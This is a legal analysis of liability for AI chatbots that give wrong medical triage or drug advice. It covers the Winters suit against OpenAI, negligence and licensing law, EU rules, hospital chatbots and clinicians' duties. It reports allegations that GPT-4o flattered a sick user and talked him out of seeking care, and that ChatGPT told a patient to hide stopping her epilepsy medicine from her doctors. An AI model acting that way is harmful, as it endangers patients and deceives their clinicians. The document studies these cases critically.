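California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in a foreseeable way. It fails the second if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Under this second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Under either test, the defect must have been a substantial factor in the harm.

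Winters's best argument is that several features of ChatGPT combined to make its bad advice persuasive. It retained details of his illnesses and beliefs, adopted the language of a preacher, agreed with him and offered to keep helping. His lawyers add that OpenAI admitted GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI can reply that the admission concerned an April 2025 update, which it rolled back, and that Winters's crisis came in June and July.

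The second test usually compares the product with a safer design, not with having no product. Winters's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous medical conversations because it already blocks requests for song lyrics. The comparison is weak because a request for lyrics is far easier to recognise than a blood clot in a description of groin pain. A simpler safeguard, such as always recommending medical care to someone who can't stand up, would be harder for OpenAI to dismiss as infeasible.

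They also cite the Mount Sinai study, but it tested a later product running a different model, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-4o performed in the summer of 2025.

Parts of the complaint look borrowed from other cases. The paragraph on consumer expectations describes delusions in a mental health crisis, and several claims rely on statutes for people suing on behalf of someone who has died, although Winters is alive. OpenAI may challenge these mistakes, but courts usually let plaintiffs correct them.

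### Failure to warn, and what disclaimers achieve

A manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knew about, or could have known about from the science of the time, if ordinary users wouldn't recognise them. Winters must also show that a proper warning would have made a difference.

He alleges that the only standing warning was a small label saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. His best argument is that the label doesn't warn users that the chatbot may talk a sick person out of going to hospital. A label that never changes is also easy to stop noticing, especially if the replies above it sound more and more like a doctor's.

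OpenAI's best defence is that his family and his church were already telling him to see a doctor, which was a better warning than any label, and that if he ignored them, he would have ignored a banner too. ChatGPT hadn't dropped its disclaimers entirely either. In June it mentioned discussing his symptoms with a neurologist and said that medication could help "with a skilled provider", though it undercut the second remark by telling him that he could probably recover without medication.

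Terms of use give a company only limited protection from liability. In California, a manufacturer can't use a contract to escape strict liability for injuries to consumers. Courts also refuse to enforce some negligence waivers for essential services. In the leading case, Tunkl v. Regents (1963), a patient had signed one on entering a hospital. Terms can still be evidence that a user knew the risks. An arbitration clause can also keep a dispute away from a jury, which may matter more to a company than any medical disclaimer.

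Winters's lawyers note that OpenAI changed its usage policy on October 29, 2025, three months after the embolism. They say the old policy prohibited users from giving others medical advice through ChatGPT, while the new one also prohibits them from getting personalised medical advice without a licensed professional. Such a rule gives the company weak protection if it knows that millions of people break it. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health about ten weeks after the policy change.

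### Negligence

Negligence may be the safest claim for a patient, because it doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is a product. The patient must show that the developer owed a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Winters makes two negligence claims, one about design and one about warnings.

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued in another case that it could not have known what a gunman at Florida State University was planning and had no duty to warn. That argument is much weaker against Winters, because the person at risk was typing his own symptoms into the product and nobody else's crime came between the advice and the injury.

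OpenAI has a stronger argument that a wrong answer doesn't prove carelessness. Nurses on telephone lines under-triage some callers, and nobody concludes that each mistake was negligent. Winters would need evidence about how OpenAI tested and supervised GPT-4o. He alleges that Altman cut months of safety testing to days so OpenAI could release the model before a competitor's launch. Internal documents could confirm or refute this, and are probably the most valuable evidence Winters's lawyers could get before trial.

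California also reduces damages by the patient's own share of fault. If a jury put the loss at $1 million and blamed Winters for 40% of it, he would get $600,000. The argument over his share would centre on his refusal to see a doctor, which his lawyers would say the chatbot had encouraged.

Since January 2026, California law has barred developers of AI systems from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Developers can still dispute causation or argue that the patient was at fault.

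### Practising medicine without a licence

California forbids anyone without a physician's certificate to practise medicine, attempt to practise it, or claim to be practising it. Winters uses this law to support a negligence claim. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court presumes a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute is meant to prevent that kind of injury and protect people like the victim. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing it acted with due care.

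The best argument for liability is that a person without a medical licence would be in legal trouble for doing what Winters alleges ChatGPT did. He alleges that it diagnosed dysautonomia, told him when to take a sedating antihistamine, approved a combination of two antidepressants and recommended one drug over others.

OpenAI could respond that the law regulates people who treat patients, and that software that answers questions is closer to a medical textbook. It could also argue that the lack of a licence injured nobody. In Brown v. Shyne (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a licence didn't show negligence, and that the patient had to prove that the treatment was careless. A California court need not follow that decision, but the same objection applies. If Winters must still prove that the advice was careless, the statute adds little to the claim.

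A broad reading would also be hard to limit. As in device law, it could cover advice to call an ambulance as well as false reassurance. The Next Web reports that Winters's lawyers want courts to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician. That would give patients strong protection, but it could lead developers to block health questions, as strict device rules might.

### Can a 2026 statute reach advice from 2025?

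California's newer statute, section 4999.9 of the Business and Professions Code, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies the state's existing restrictions on medical titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also forbids wording in an AI system's advertising or functionality that implies a licensed human professional is providing the advice.

Winters's embolism occurred almost six months before that date. California courts presume that a new law applies only to later conduct unless the legislature clearly says otherwise. In Myers v. Philip Morris (2002), for instance, the state's supreme court held that the repeal of tobacco companies' legal immunity did not apply to their conduct while the immunity was in force. Winters could argue that section 4999.9 clarifies existing restrictions, since clarifying laws can apply to earlier events. But the section extends enforcement to AI developers,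 which looks more like a change than a clarification.

The statute is more useful for his request for an injunction. An injunction governs future conduct, so a court would apply current law.

Even for conduct in 2026, it isn't clear that ChatGPT's replies would break this law. Winters alleges that the chatbot sounded authoritative and acted as though it knew his medical history, but he doesn't quote a message in which it called itself a doctor. His lawyers have to argue that confident medical advice implies a licence, and by that standard almost any fluent answer about symptoms would break the law. The statute applies much more clearly to a chatbot that gives itself a medical title.

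### Is the advice protected speech?

The First Amendment limits liability for speech, and the mushroom case shows that concern for free speech can protect even publishers of dangerous mistakes. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's replies are speech, or at least information that users have a right to receive, and that a duty to be accurate would make companies withhold useful answers.

Patients can reasonably reply that advice to one person about their own body differs from a book for the public. Doctors can face malpractice claims over spoken advice alone, and it would be strange if a company could avoid liability by automating the same conversation. However, a doctor has taken on a patient, and OpenAI insists that it hasn't.

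In the Character.AI case, the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's free-speech argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). She was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. *AI in Health Care*, a summary of these cases by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that Character.AI and Google settled with five families this January, so the ruling is unlikely to reach an appeals court.

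Another federal defense, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. It fits chatbots poorly because the developer's own model generates the reply.

### What Winters wants from the court

Besides damages, including punitive damages, Winters wants the court to make OpenAI:

- end conversations automatically when someone needs immediate medical help
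- refuse all requests for diagnosis and treatment, in a way that users can't get around
- destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it, and delete training data drawn from its users
- warn that ChatGPT may cause psychological dependence and give dangerous medical advice
- disclose where its training data comes from and keep auditable records of it
- pause its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe

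Some of these demands would help patients more than others. Ending a conversation with someone who is having a heart attack could harm them unless the last message tells them to call an ambulance. The demand about GPT-4o matters less now that OpenAI has retired the model.

The three remaining claims are less central to triage. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows an injunction and the return of money but not compensation for an injury. Another would hold Altman personally liable, on the theory that he voluntarily took charge of safety testing and rushed it. The last is that ChatGPT violated Winters's constitutional right to privacy by interfering with his thinking. This is an inventive use of privacy law, and it would be hard to keep it from covering other persuasive products.

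### Suits over drug advice

The Next Web cites a report that Winters's suit is the first known attempt to hold a general-purpose chatbot liable for bad medical advice. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as medical advice, because Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott had sued OpenAI two months earlier over the death of their son, Sam Nelson. According to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), the 19-year-old used ChatGPT for guidance on combining drugs, and it encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. His parents say that Xanax, kratom and alcohol killed him in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that they also allege the chatbot suggested adding Benadryl.

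In late October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who died in February, also sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medicine, which they regard as practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports a reduction in her lamotrigine from 400 milligrams a day to zero. Her parents also say that the chatbot advised her to hide the change from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*.

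In the drug cases, the chatbot allegedly told someone to do something dangerous, and the main question is whether doing it killed them. That can still be disputed, since people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medicine. But it avoids the long chain of hypothetical steps in Winters's account of delay, where under-triage leaves a dangerous illness untreated and the patient has to prove what doctors would have done in time. It is also easier to show that the advice was wrong in the drug cases, because drug labels warn against stopping anti-seizure medicine abruptly, while doctors often disagree about whether a set of symptoms is an emergency.

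Wan died after section 4999.9 took effect. If some of the advice about her medicine dates from 2026, her parents may avoid the timing problem that Winters faces.

### When states sue

States can act without waiting for a patient to be injured. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character.AI under the state's Medical Practice Act, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals and that one invented a licence number, according to ArentFox Schiff. This is a stronger licensing case than Winters's because a false licence number is far easier to prove than a subtle implication of expertise.

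Other states have passed similar laws. Oregon bars AI systems from using nursing titles, and Illinois and Nevada restrict AI in mental health care. ArentFox Schiff also point to new statutes in Delaware and Tennessee, and advise health care providers to check whether their tools diagnose, recommend treatments or deliver personalised health plans. Laws about titles do little to improve triage, because a chatbot can truthfully tell a user that it isn't a doctor and still advise someone having a stroke to go to sleep.

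Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and they cite dangerous medical advice as one example of harm. A state suing over misleading claims usually doesn't have to prove that a particular reply injured a particular patient, which is the hardest part of Winters's case. But a state's victory might bring fines and new safeguards without compensating Winters.

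### The coordinated case in San Francisco

ArentFox Schiff report that Winters's suit has joined a group of cases before a single court. San Francisco Superior Court set up the group, officially Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, in a February order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The group began with twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that they came from counties including Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego, and that the court found common questions of law and fact.

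In a coordinated proceeding, one court handles the shared disputes before trial, so a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect every plaintiff in the group. It isn't a class action, and each plaintiff still has to prove their own injury. Several of the original cases concern suicide or delusions, so the court may largely settle the law on very different facts before anyone considers the evidence about Winters's clots.

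In July, The Next Web reported that courts had not yet decided whether such a chatbot is a defective product, a negligent adviser or a tool that people misuse. Bernard and Hendrix report that lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco on October 14, which are expected to join the existing group of lawsuits. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a family suing OpenAI separately has won an early ruling that lets their case continue. The ruling doesn't mean that the court accepted their account.

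### How the new EU rules differ

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) removes the first obstacle that Winters faces, because it defines software as a product and its introductory text lists AI systems as an example. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers products put on the market or into service after that date, including free products that a company supplies as part of its business.

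| Question | California | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Unsettled | Yes |
| Must the patient prove carelessness? | Not for strict liability, if it applies | No |
| Can the patient get the developer's records? | Yes, through broad pretrial discovery | Yes, if the claim is plausible, within limits |
| Can a court presume a defect? | No, but the maker must justify a design that caused injury | Yes, in several situations |
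| Can contract terms exclude liability? | Not strict liability to consumers | No |
| Punitive damages? | Possible | Not provided for |

The disclosure rule is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in California, because many European courts give claimants little access to an opponent's documents. A patient with enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its triage tests. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.

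A court will presume that the product was defective if the developer doesn't comply with such an order, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If the patient has established a defect and the harm is typical of that defect, the court will presume that the defect caused the harm. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

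These rules would help with parts of a triage case. A patient may find it difficult to use a broken safety rule to have a defect presumed if a general chatbot isn't a medical device, since the safety rules for devices then don't apply. The rule on complexity could make it easier to prove that an earlier scan would have found a clot. It is less likely to help prove that the patient would have gone to hospital, because that isn't a technical question. A court can also reduce the damages if the patient was partly at fault.

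The introductory text of the EU's product liability directive also excludes information from the definition of a product, giving the contents of e-books and media files as examples. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's top court ruled against an Austrian woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours. The columnist had meant two to five minutes, but the court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

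A chatbot's developer will probably argue that "see a doctor within 48 hours" is information too. The patient can reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's words, whereas the chatbot is software that took in symptoms and produced the wrong output. I expect that reply to succeed for a product sold for triage, but I'm less sure about a general assistant. National courts, and eventually the EU's top court, will have to decide.

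The start date may matter less for chatbots than for most products. The directive treats a product as newly marketed when it is substantially modified, and developers replace their models every few months. A major new model in 2027 would probably bring ChatGPT under the new rules. The rules still wouldn't cover the advice GPT-4o gave in the summer of 2025, even if Winters had lived in the EU.

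## When are clinicians and health systems responsible?

Clinicians and health systems usually owe no duty to a stranger who asks ChatGPT about a pain, because they have not taken that person on as a patient. A hospital that offers its own chatbot probably does owe its patients reasonable care, even if its terms of use disclaim that duty. No court appears to have decided a case about a hospital's triage chatbot, so lawyers are reasoning from older cases about doctors and receptionists.

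### How a duty of care arises

A negligence claim can succeed only if the defendant owed the patient a duty of care. A doctor normally takes on this duty by agreeing to treat or advise someone, but some courts don't require such an agreement. In Warren v. Dinter (2019), a nurse practitioner phoned a hospital doctor about a woman with signs of infection. The doctor allegedly said she didn't need admission, and she died three days later. Minnesota's supreme court held that he could owe her a duty although he had never met her, because he could foresee that she would be harmed if the nurse relied on bad advice.

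A hospital can also owe patients a duty of care over what staff without medical training tell them. In the UK Supreme Court case *Darnley (Appellant) v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust (Respondent)* (2018), a man had gone to an emergency department in 2010 with a head injury. The receptionist told him he would wait four to five hours, and he left after 19 minutes. A nurse would actually have assessed him within about half an hour. NHS Resolution's *Supreme Court Judgment* (2018) reports the trial judge's finding that he would have stayed if he had known this, and would have avoided his permanent injury. The court unanimously found that the trust owed him a duty and breached it (Thomas, 2018, *Supreme Court rules that hospital receptionist owes a duty of care*).

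A hospital chatbot that wrongly tells a patient to wait two days resembles the receptionist in Darnley's case. The main difference is that Darnley had already booked in at the emergency department, while the chatbot's user may be at home. This difference matters less if the hospital restricts the chatbot to existing patients and connects it to their records.

Someone who consults a consumer chatbot alone has no such relationship with a hospital or doctor. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* contrasts licensed providers, who have professional duties and malpractice liability, with chatbot companies, which have only a contract with the user. The user's own doctor can't correct the chatbot's advice without knowing about it. American emergency departments must screen anyone who arrives and asks for care, but not someone still deciding whether to come. Courts haven't settled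 whether the developer owes the user a duty.

### Hospital chatbots and their terms of use

In April 2026, Hartford HealthCare began offering a chatbot called PatientGPT to tens of thousands of its patients in Connecticut. Palmer (2026) reports in *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role in patients’ health* that it answers general questions conversationally but switches to an intake mode when patients ask about their own symptoms. This mode draws on fixed clinical flowcharts and directs patients to a service such as a telehealth visit or the emergency room. If the case is urgent, the chatbot refuses to answer further questions.

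This is triage, and Hartford's chief executive, Jeffrey Flaks, says in the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026) that the chatbot "is able to triage" when a patient may need a visit. But under Hartford HealthCare's *Terms of Service*, its assessments are not clinical advice "even when" they follow clinical protocols, and its AI tools aren't intended to function as medical devices. Under American device law, Flaks's remark could count as evidence of the product's intended purpose.

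Atlantic Health, in New Jersey, offers a version of PatientGPT from the same developer, K Health. EMARKETER's *Atlantic Health brings PatientGPT into MyChart portal for personalized health guidance* reports that the chatbot directs patients to the right level of care and brings in a clinician when needed. Atlantic Health's *Virtual care platform terms of use*, updated in July 2026, say that the platform is "not intended to identify emergencies" and that staff don't routinely review conversations. In California, Hoag (2026) makes users of its Ask Hoag chatbot agree not to seek advice about "medical emergencies or urgent health conditions", but a patient asking whether a symptom is urgent can't know whether the question breaks that rule.

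Both PatientGPT contracts also limit what an injured patient could recover. Atlantic caps its total liability at $100 and sends most disputes to individual arbitration. Hartford caps its liability at $100 or the patient's fees for the past year, whichever is greater, and patients give up a jury trial. Both contracts set a one-year deadline for claims and provide that K Health has no liability to the patient.

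A court might refuse to enforce much of this. In Hanks v. Powder Ridge (2005), Connecticut's supreme court used reasoning similar to California's Tunkl decision to reject a snow-tubing park's waiver of negligence claims. It would be odd if a hospital could disclaim more than the park could. English law doesn't let a business or public body exclude liability for injuries that its negligence causes. But few injured patients will know this, and a $100 cap may deter many from suing.

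### Choosing and supervising the chatbot

Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. A chatbot isn't an employee, so the doctrine doesn't clearly apply, but a hospital probably won't escape liability for that reason. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A patient could likewise argue that advice in a hospital's portal is the hospital's advice. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* notes that patients may reasonably take a chatbot's presence in the portal as an endorsement.

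A hospital can also be negligent by choosing a poor tool or failing to supervise it. ArentFox Schiff argue that institutions that authorise AI tools take on a duty to ensure those tools meet the standard of care. A patient suing over PatientGPT would therefore want to know what Hartford knew before launch. Palmer reports that deliberate attempts to make the chatbot fail succeeded in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios, and that the errors included under-triage. Adam Rodman, a physician in Boston, told her that this rate isn't abnormal for that kind of test, but that nobody can interpret it without knowing the scenarios.

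Hartford then ran a pilot of 400 real conversations, with a provider monitoring each one, and K Health's founder reported no apparent safety problems. If there were no failures in n independent conversations, the highest true failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 400 conversations this is about 0.7%. However, only about a third of conversations in early testing concerned the patient's own symptoms. If the same was true in the pilot, and 5% of those conversations were emergencies, there were about seven emergencies. Missing none of seven is compatible with a miss rate as high as 35%.

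Since launch, providers have reviewed about 20 randomly chosen conversations a day, and a separate AI agent checks every conversation. If patients had 500 conversations a day, providers would review about 4% of them, perhaps too late to help. Laurah Turner of the University of Cincinnati asked Palmer what would happen to a patient whom the chatbot under-triaged and the reviewing agent never flagged. A hospital that relied on that agent would need evidence that it catches the chatbot's mistakes.

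The law may also discourage hospitals from monitoring patients' chatbot conversations. A hospital that promises to monitor them can be sued for doing it badly, while telling patients that nobody monitors them gives a hospital a partial defence. Hartford's approach is safer for patients than no review, but it also creates more evidence for a plaintiff.

Similar reasoning applies to insurers that offer triage chatbots. An added problem is that an insurer can save money when members stay home. In the United States, federal law on employer health plans blocks many state-law suits over coverage decisions, but advice about urgency isn't obviously a coverage decision.

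### Who pays under the vendor's contract

A hospital's contract with a developer can include an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* describes how developers try to exclude harm from the chatbot's outputs, limit the indemnity to the chatbot's intended use, and cap what they pay. For a triage chatbot, excluding that harm removes most of the protection a hospital would want. One sample clause instead makes the developer liable if outputs fall below an agreed accuracy standard. A hospital could include a maximum under-triage rate for emergencies in that standard.

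Suppose a jury awards a patient $2 million against a hospital, and the chatbot's developer has capped its indemnity at $500,000. The hospital or its insurer pays the other $1.5 million. The indemnity doesn't reduce the patient's award, but it affects how much the hospital and the developer each stand to lose from a dangerous product. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Stanford law professor Michelle Mello advises hospitals to bargain for indemnification, adequate developer insurance and the removal of disclaimers from standard terms, and she thinks it is a buyer's market. Hartford is in an unusual position because it owns a stake in K Health, so it bears some of the cost whichever of them pays.

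### The patient who arrives late

A clinician is responsible for a patient's care once the patient seeks it, but not for the hours lost beforehand. MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk* warns that clinicians may face scrutiny for missing later warning signs even if a chatbot contributed to the delay. Clinicians can reduce this risk by asking when the symptoms began and what advice the patient has followed, because someone who has waited two days on a chatbot's advice may be sicker than their calm manner suggests.

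When both a chatbot and a doctor cause delay, the patient may be unable to prove a case against either. Surgery for testicular torsion saves the testicle in roughly 90% of cases within six hours, 50% at 12 hours and 10% at 24. Suppose a chatbot keeps 100 boys at home until hour 12, and doctors then miss the diagnosis until hour 24. Ninety of the boys lose the testicle. Ten of them would have lost it anyway, 40 lost it because of the chatbot's delay, and 40 because of the doctors' delay. For any one of the 90, each delay has a 40/90, or 44%, chance of having caused the loss. That is below the usual "more likely than not" standard, although the two delays together caused 89% of the losses. Many American states let patients claim for a lost chance of recovery, which would help these boys. The House of Lords declined to allow such a claim for a delayed cancer diagnosis in Gregg v Scott (2005).

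### The patient who brings a chatbot's advice to a visit

If a patient mentions wrong advice from a chatbot, the clinician probably has to correct it. Meghan O'Connor, a health lawyer, told MedCity News (2026) that failing to do so could become a malpractice issue, judged by what a reasonable provider would have done with the same information.

Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, think clinicians may eventually have to ask patients whether they have used a chatbot for advice on medications or symptoms, and recommend adding the question to intake. In an American Medical Association survey they cite, 29% of physicians said no patient had ever told them about using AI, although 30% thought most patients used it. Following common practice might not protect doctors who don't ask. Mello points out that under the American Law Institute's 2024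 restatement of malpractice law, the standard is what competent providers would do, even if common practice falls short of it.

The case for a duty to ask patients about chatbot advice is stronger for medicines than for triage. Clinicians already have to find out what a patient is taking, and stopping a drug on a chatbot's advice can change the treatment the patient needs. For symptoms, a good history should reveal the danger even if a chatbot played it down. No court appears to have recognised a separate duty to ask.

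Malpractice insurers mainly advise doctors on how to respond when patients bring in chatbot advice. COPIC's *When Patients Bring AI into the Exam Room*, published in 2026, recommends acknowledging the patient's effort, explaining how the chatbot's advice applies to them, and recording the reasons for accepting or declining it. It suggests writing "patient inquired about" in the chart instead of "patient insists". Most of its examples involve patients who want more tests, so it is less useful for patients whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured.

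In *ChatGPT Health* (2026), Clyde & Co expects claims in England from patients whose doctors didn't follow an "AI-backed" view of their condition. Such a claim would usually fail if a responsible body of medical opinion supported the doctor and that opinion was logical. Boerger's *When the Patient Gets the Preview*, in an American malpractice insurers' magazine, says plaintiffs may fault providers both for relying on AI and for not using it. Boerger also writes that errors by generative AI don't themselves create liability for these insurers. If so, they won't pay for a consumer chatbot's mistake unless a doctor they cover also made a mistake.

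### The clinician asked to approve the chatbot's triage

A nurse or doctor who approves a chatbot's recommendation takes on responsibility for it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warns that providers who "rubber stamp" AI assessments risk a negligence claim. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American licensing boards, advised in 2024 that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. Britain's General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. The American Medical Association puts more responsibility on developers, and its policy calls on those who make autonomous clinical systems to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses.

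These principles are fair only if the clinician has a real chance to catch the error. A nurse who reviews 40 conversations an hour has 90 seconds for each. If the chatbot never asked about breathlessness, it won't be in the transcript, and a reviewing nurse who can't contact the patient has no way to find out, whereas a telephone nurse can ask. A nurse's approval of the chatbot's advice is therefore worth much less than the nurse's own triage, even if the nurse's name is in the record either way.

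Mello recommends keeping the inputs, outputs, software version and reasons for each decision. These records help a careful clinician defend a reasonable mistake, and could also show that a hospital gave its reviewers an impossible workload.

### England's named safety officers

English health services use two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Both would apply to a triage chatbot that an NHS hospital offered to its patients. The manufacturer and the hospital would each have a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, to oversee the safety work. The chatbot's hazard log might list "tells a patient with a heart attack to wait", along with the possible causes, the safeguards and the remaining risk.

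According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018. NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but the law requires health bodies only to "have regard to" them. Since July 2025 the law has allowed information standards to impose a stricter duty to comply, and since February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers for future revisions, not the current versions. Focus groups in 2025 found that enforcement was too weak and that the standards left gaps on AI.

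According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, manufacturers must comply with DCB0129 even if they follow the international risk standard for medical devices. The English model adds to device law by also requiring the hospital to examine how its own patients and staff will use the product. However, it doesn't provide compensation or cover patients who use ChatGPT independently of the NHS.

Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in *Accountability for large language models in health care*, want hospitals everywhere to name in advance the people responsible for a model. In their example of a triage chatbot, the developer's safety officer is responsible for the model's performance, a deputy medical director for approving its use, and the head of emergency services for overriding it and reporting incidents. A single serious under-triage would lead to the chatbot's suspension. A clinician would also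 have to confirm every decision about urgency, so the chatbot could not send patients home by itself at night.

### One missed emergency, three routes

In an invented case, a woman who had a knee replacement ten days ago tells a chatbot at ten in the evening that she has a sore calf and is breathless on the stairs. The chatbot tells her to see a doctor within 48 hours, but a clot in her lung nearly kills her that night.

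A consumer chatbot may not have known about the patient's operation. A hospital portal chatbot could have found it in her record, which would make the mistake harder to defend. In a third version of the case, a nurse reads the exchange and approves the advice.

| | Consumer chatbot | Hospital portal chatbot | Chatbot with nurse review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had a duty? | Perhaps the developer, no clinician | Very probably the hospital, perhaps the developer | The nurse and the hospital, perhaps the developer |
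| Who could have caught the error? | The patient or her family | Hospital reviewers, if they saw the chat in time | The nurse, before the advice went out |
| Who holds the records? | The developer and the patient | The developer and probably the hospital, though the chat may not be in her chart | The hospital, with technical logs at the developer |
| Who would pay? | The patient and her health insurer, unless she wins against the developer | The hospital or its insurer if the terms don't hold, then perhaps the developer through an indemnity | Usually the hospital or its insurer, then perhaps the developer |

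The accountability gap is widest for the consumer chatbot, in the hours between the wrong reply and the patient's first contact with a clinician. During that time, nobody has a settled duty to notice the error or to compensate her if she is harmed. If her surgical team didn't warn her about clots when she went home, that would be a separate failing. The gap affects most users, since hospital chatbots are new and reach far fewer people than ChatGPT.

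A patient who used the portal chatbot probably has someone to sue, but may struggle to prove what happened. Atlantic's chatbot conversations enter the medical record only if the patient pastes them into a message or a provider adds them. A lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance* notes that developers often hold the logs a hospital would need to explain a failure. Nurse review mostly solves this problem for the patient, but the nurse can then be blamed for failures that are partly the developer's or the hospital's fault.

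### Can existing law fill the gap?

Mello writes that liability tends to take the place of regulation when an area is under-regulated. Etkin and Joralemon give one reason this might happen with chatbots. Under American law, drug makers can often satisfy their duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor, whom courts call a learned intermediary. When a chatbot advises a patient directly, no doctor is involved, so the developer loses that protection. On this view, courts can hold developers responsible for consumer chatbots and apply ordinary malpractice law to clinicians.

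Other scholars expect that clinicians will be blamed for tools they can't inspect. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) argues that the learned-intermediary rule assumes the doctor is well placed to evaluate the product's risks, but a clinician is less able than the developer to detect a fluent but fabricated answer. English barristers at Outer Temple Chambers describe how developers can use human oversight as a "firewall against liability". Mourão and Juliasse warn that the nearest human operator tends to get the blame for the wider system's failures.

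The critics are most persuasive about nurse review, where a hospital could add a nominal check mainly to have someone to blame. Malpractice law can deal with part of that problem, because a patient can sue the hospital for giving its reviewers too little time, but it can do much less about consumer chatbots. A stricter duty for doctors to ask about AI might protect patients who reach an appointment, but it wouldn't help the woman with the clot, who went to bed without speaking to anyone. In her case, whether existing law can fill the gap depends almost entirely on whether courts make developers pay damages.

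## Which design changes reduce wrong advice, and at what cost?

The woman with the clot spoke to nobody that evening, so only a better reply from the chatbot could have helped her in time. The safeguard with the best test results bases the model's advice on the written guidelines that telephone nurses use. It reduced both under-triage and over-triage, but only on tidy notes written to fit those guidelines. Most other safeguards reduce one error but increase the other, or have no published results for triage.

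### Making the model follow a nurse's guideline

In ALLMTS, the system that Janiszewski and colleagues built, a language model (GPT-5.2) does the reading and a fixed rule makes the decision. It starts from a short intake note of the kind a nurse writes during a call:

1. The model extracts the patient's age and sex, if the note gives them, and the main reason for the call.
2. A search program compares the note with the titles of 314 adult guidelines and keeps the 50 closest matches.
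3. The model picks one guideline from that list. The software rejects any other title, so the model can't invent a guideline.
4. The model answers every question in the guideline, at every level of urgency, with true or false.
5. The software reads the answers from the most urgent level down, and the first "true" determines the disposition.

For example, the answer to one question is yes if the patient is vomiting and the vomit contains blood or looks like coffee grounds, unless there were only a few red streaks on one occasion. The model evaluates each part of the question, and ordinary code combines the results. The model never rates the overall urgency of the case.

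The team compared ALLMTS with three simpler uses of the same model on 566 cases with 14 possible dispositions:

| Method | Accuracy | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Model with web search | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Model that reads the chosen guideline and decides | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| ALLMTS | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Giving the model the right guideline produced most of the improvement. Checking the questions one by one added another five points and left a record of which answer decided the case.

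The score of 0.47 understates how well the model alone triages, because some of the 14 dispositions differ only in details such as whether to call a doctor or visit one within 24 hours. When the team used five broad levels of urgency, the model alone scored 0.67, still far below ALLMTS at 0.96.

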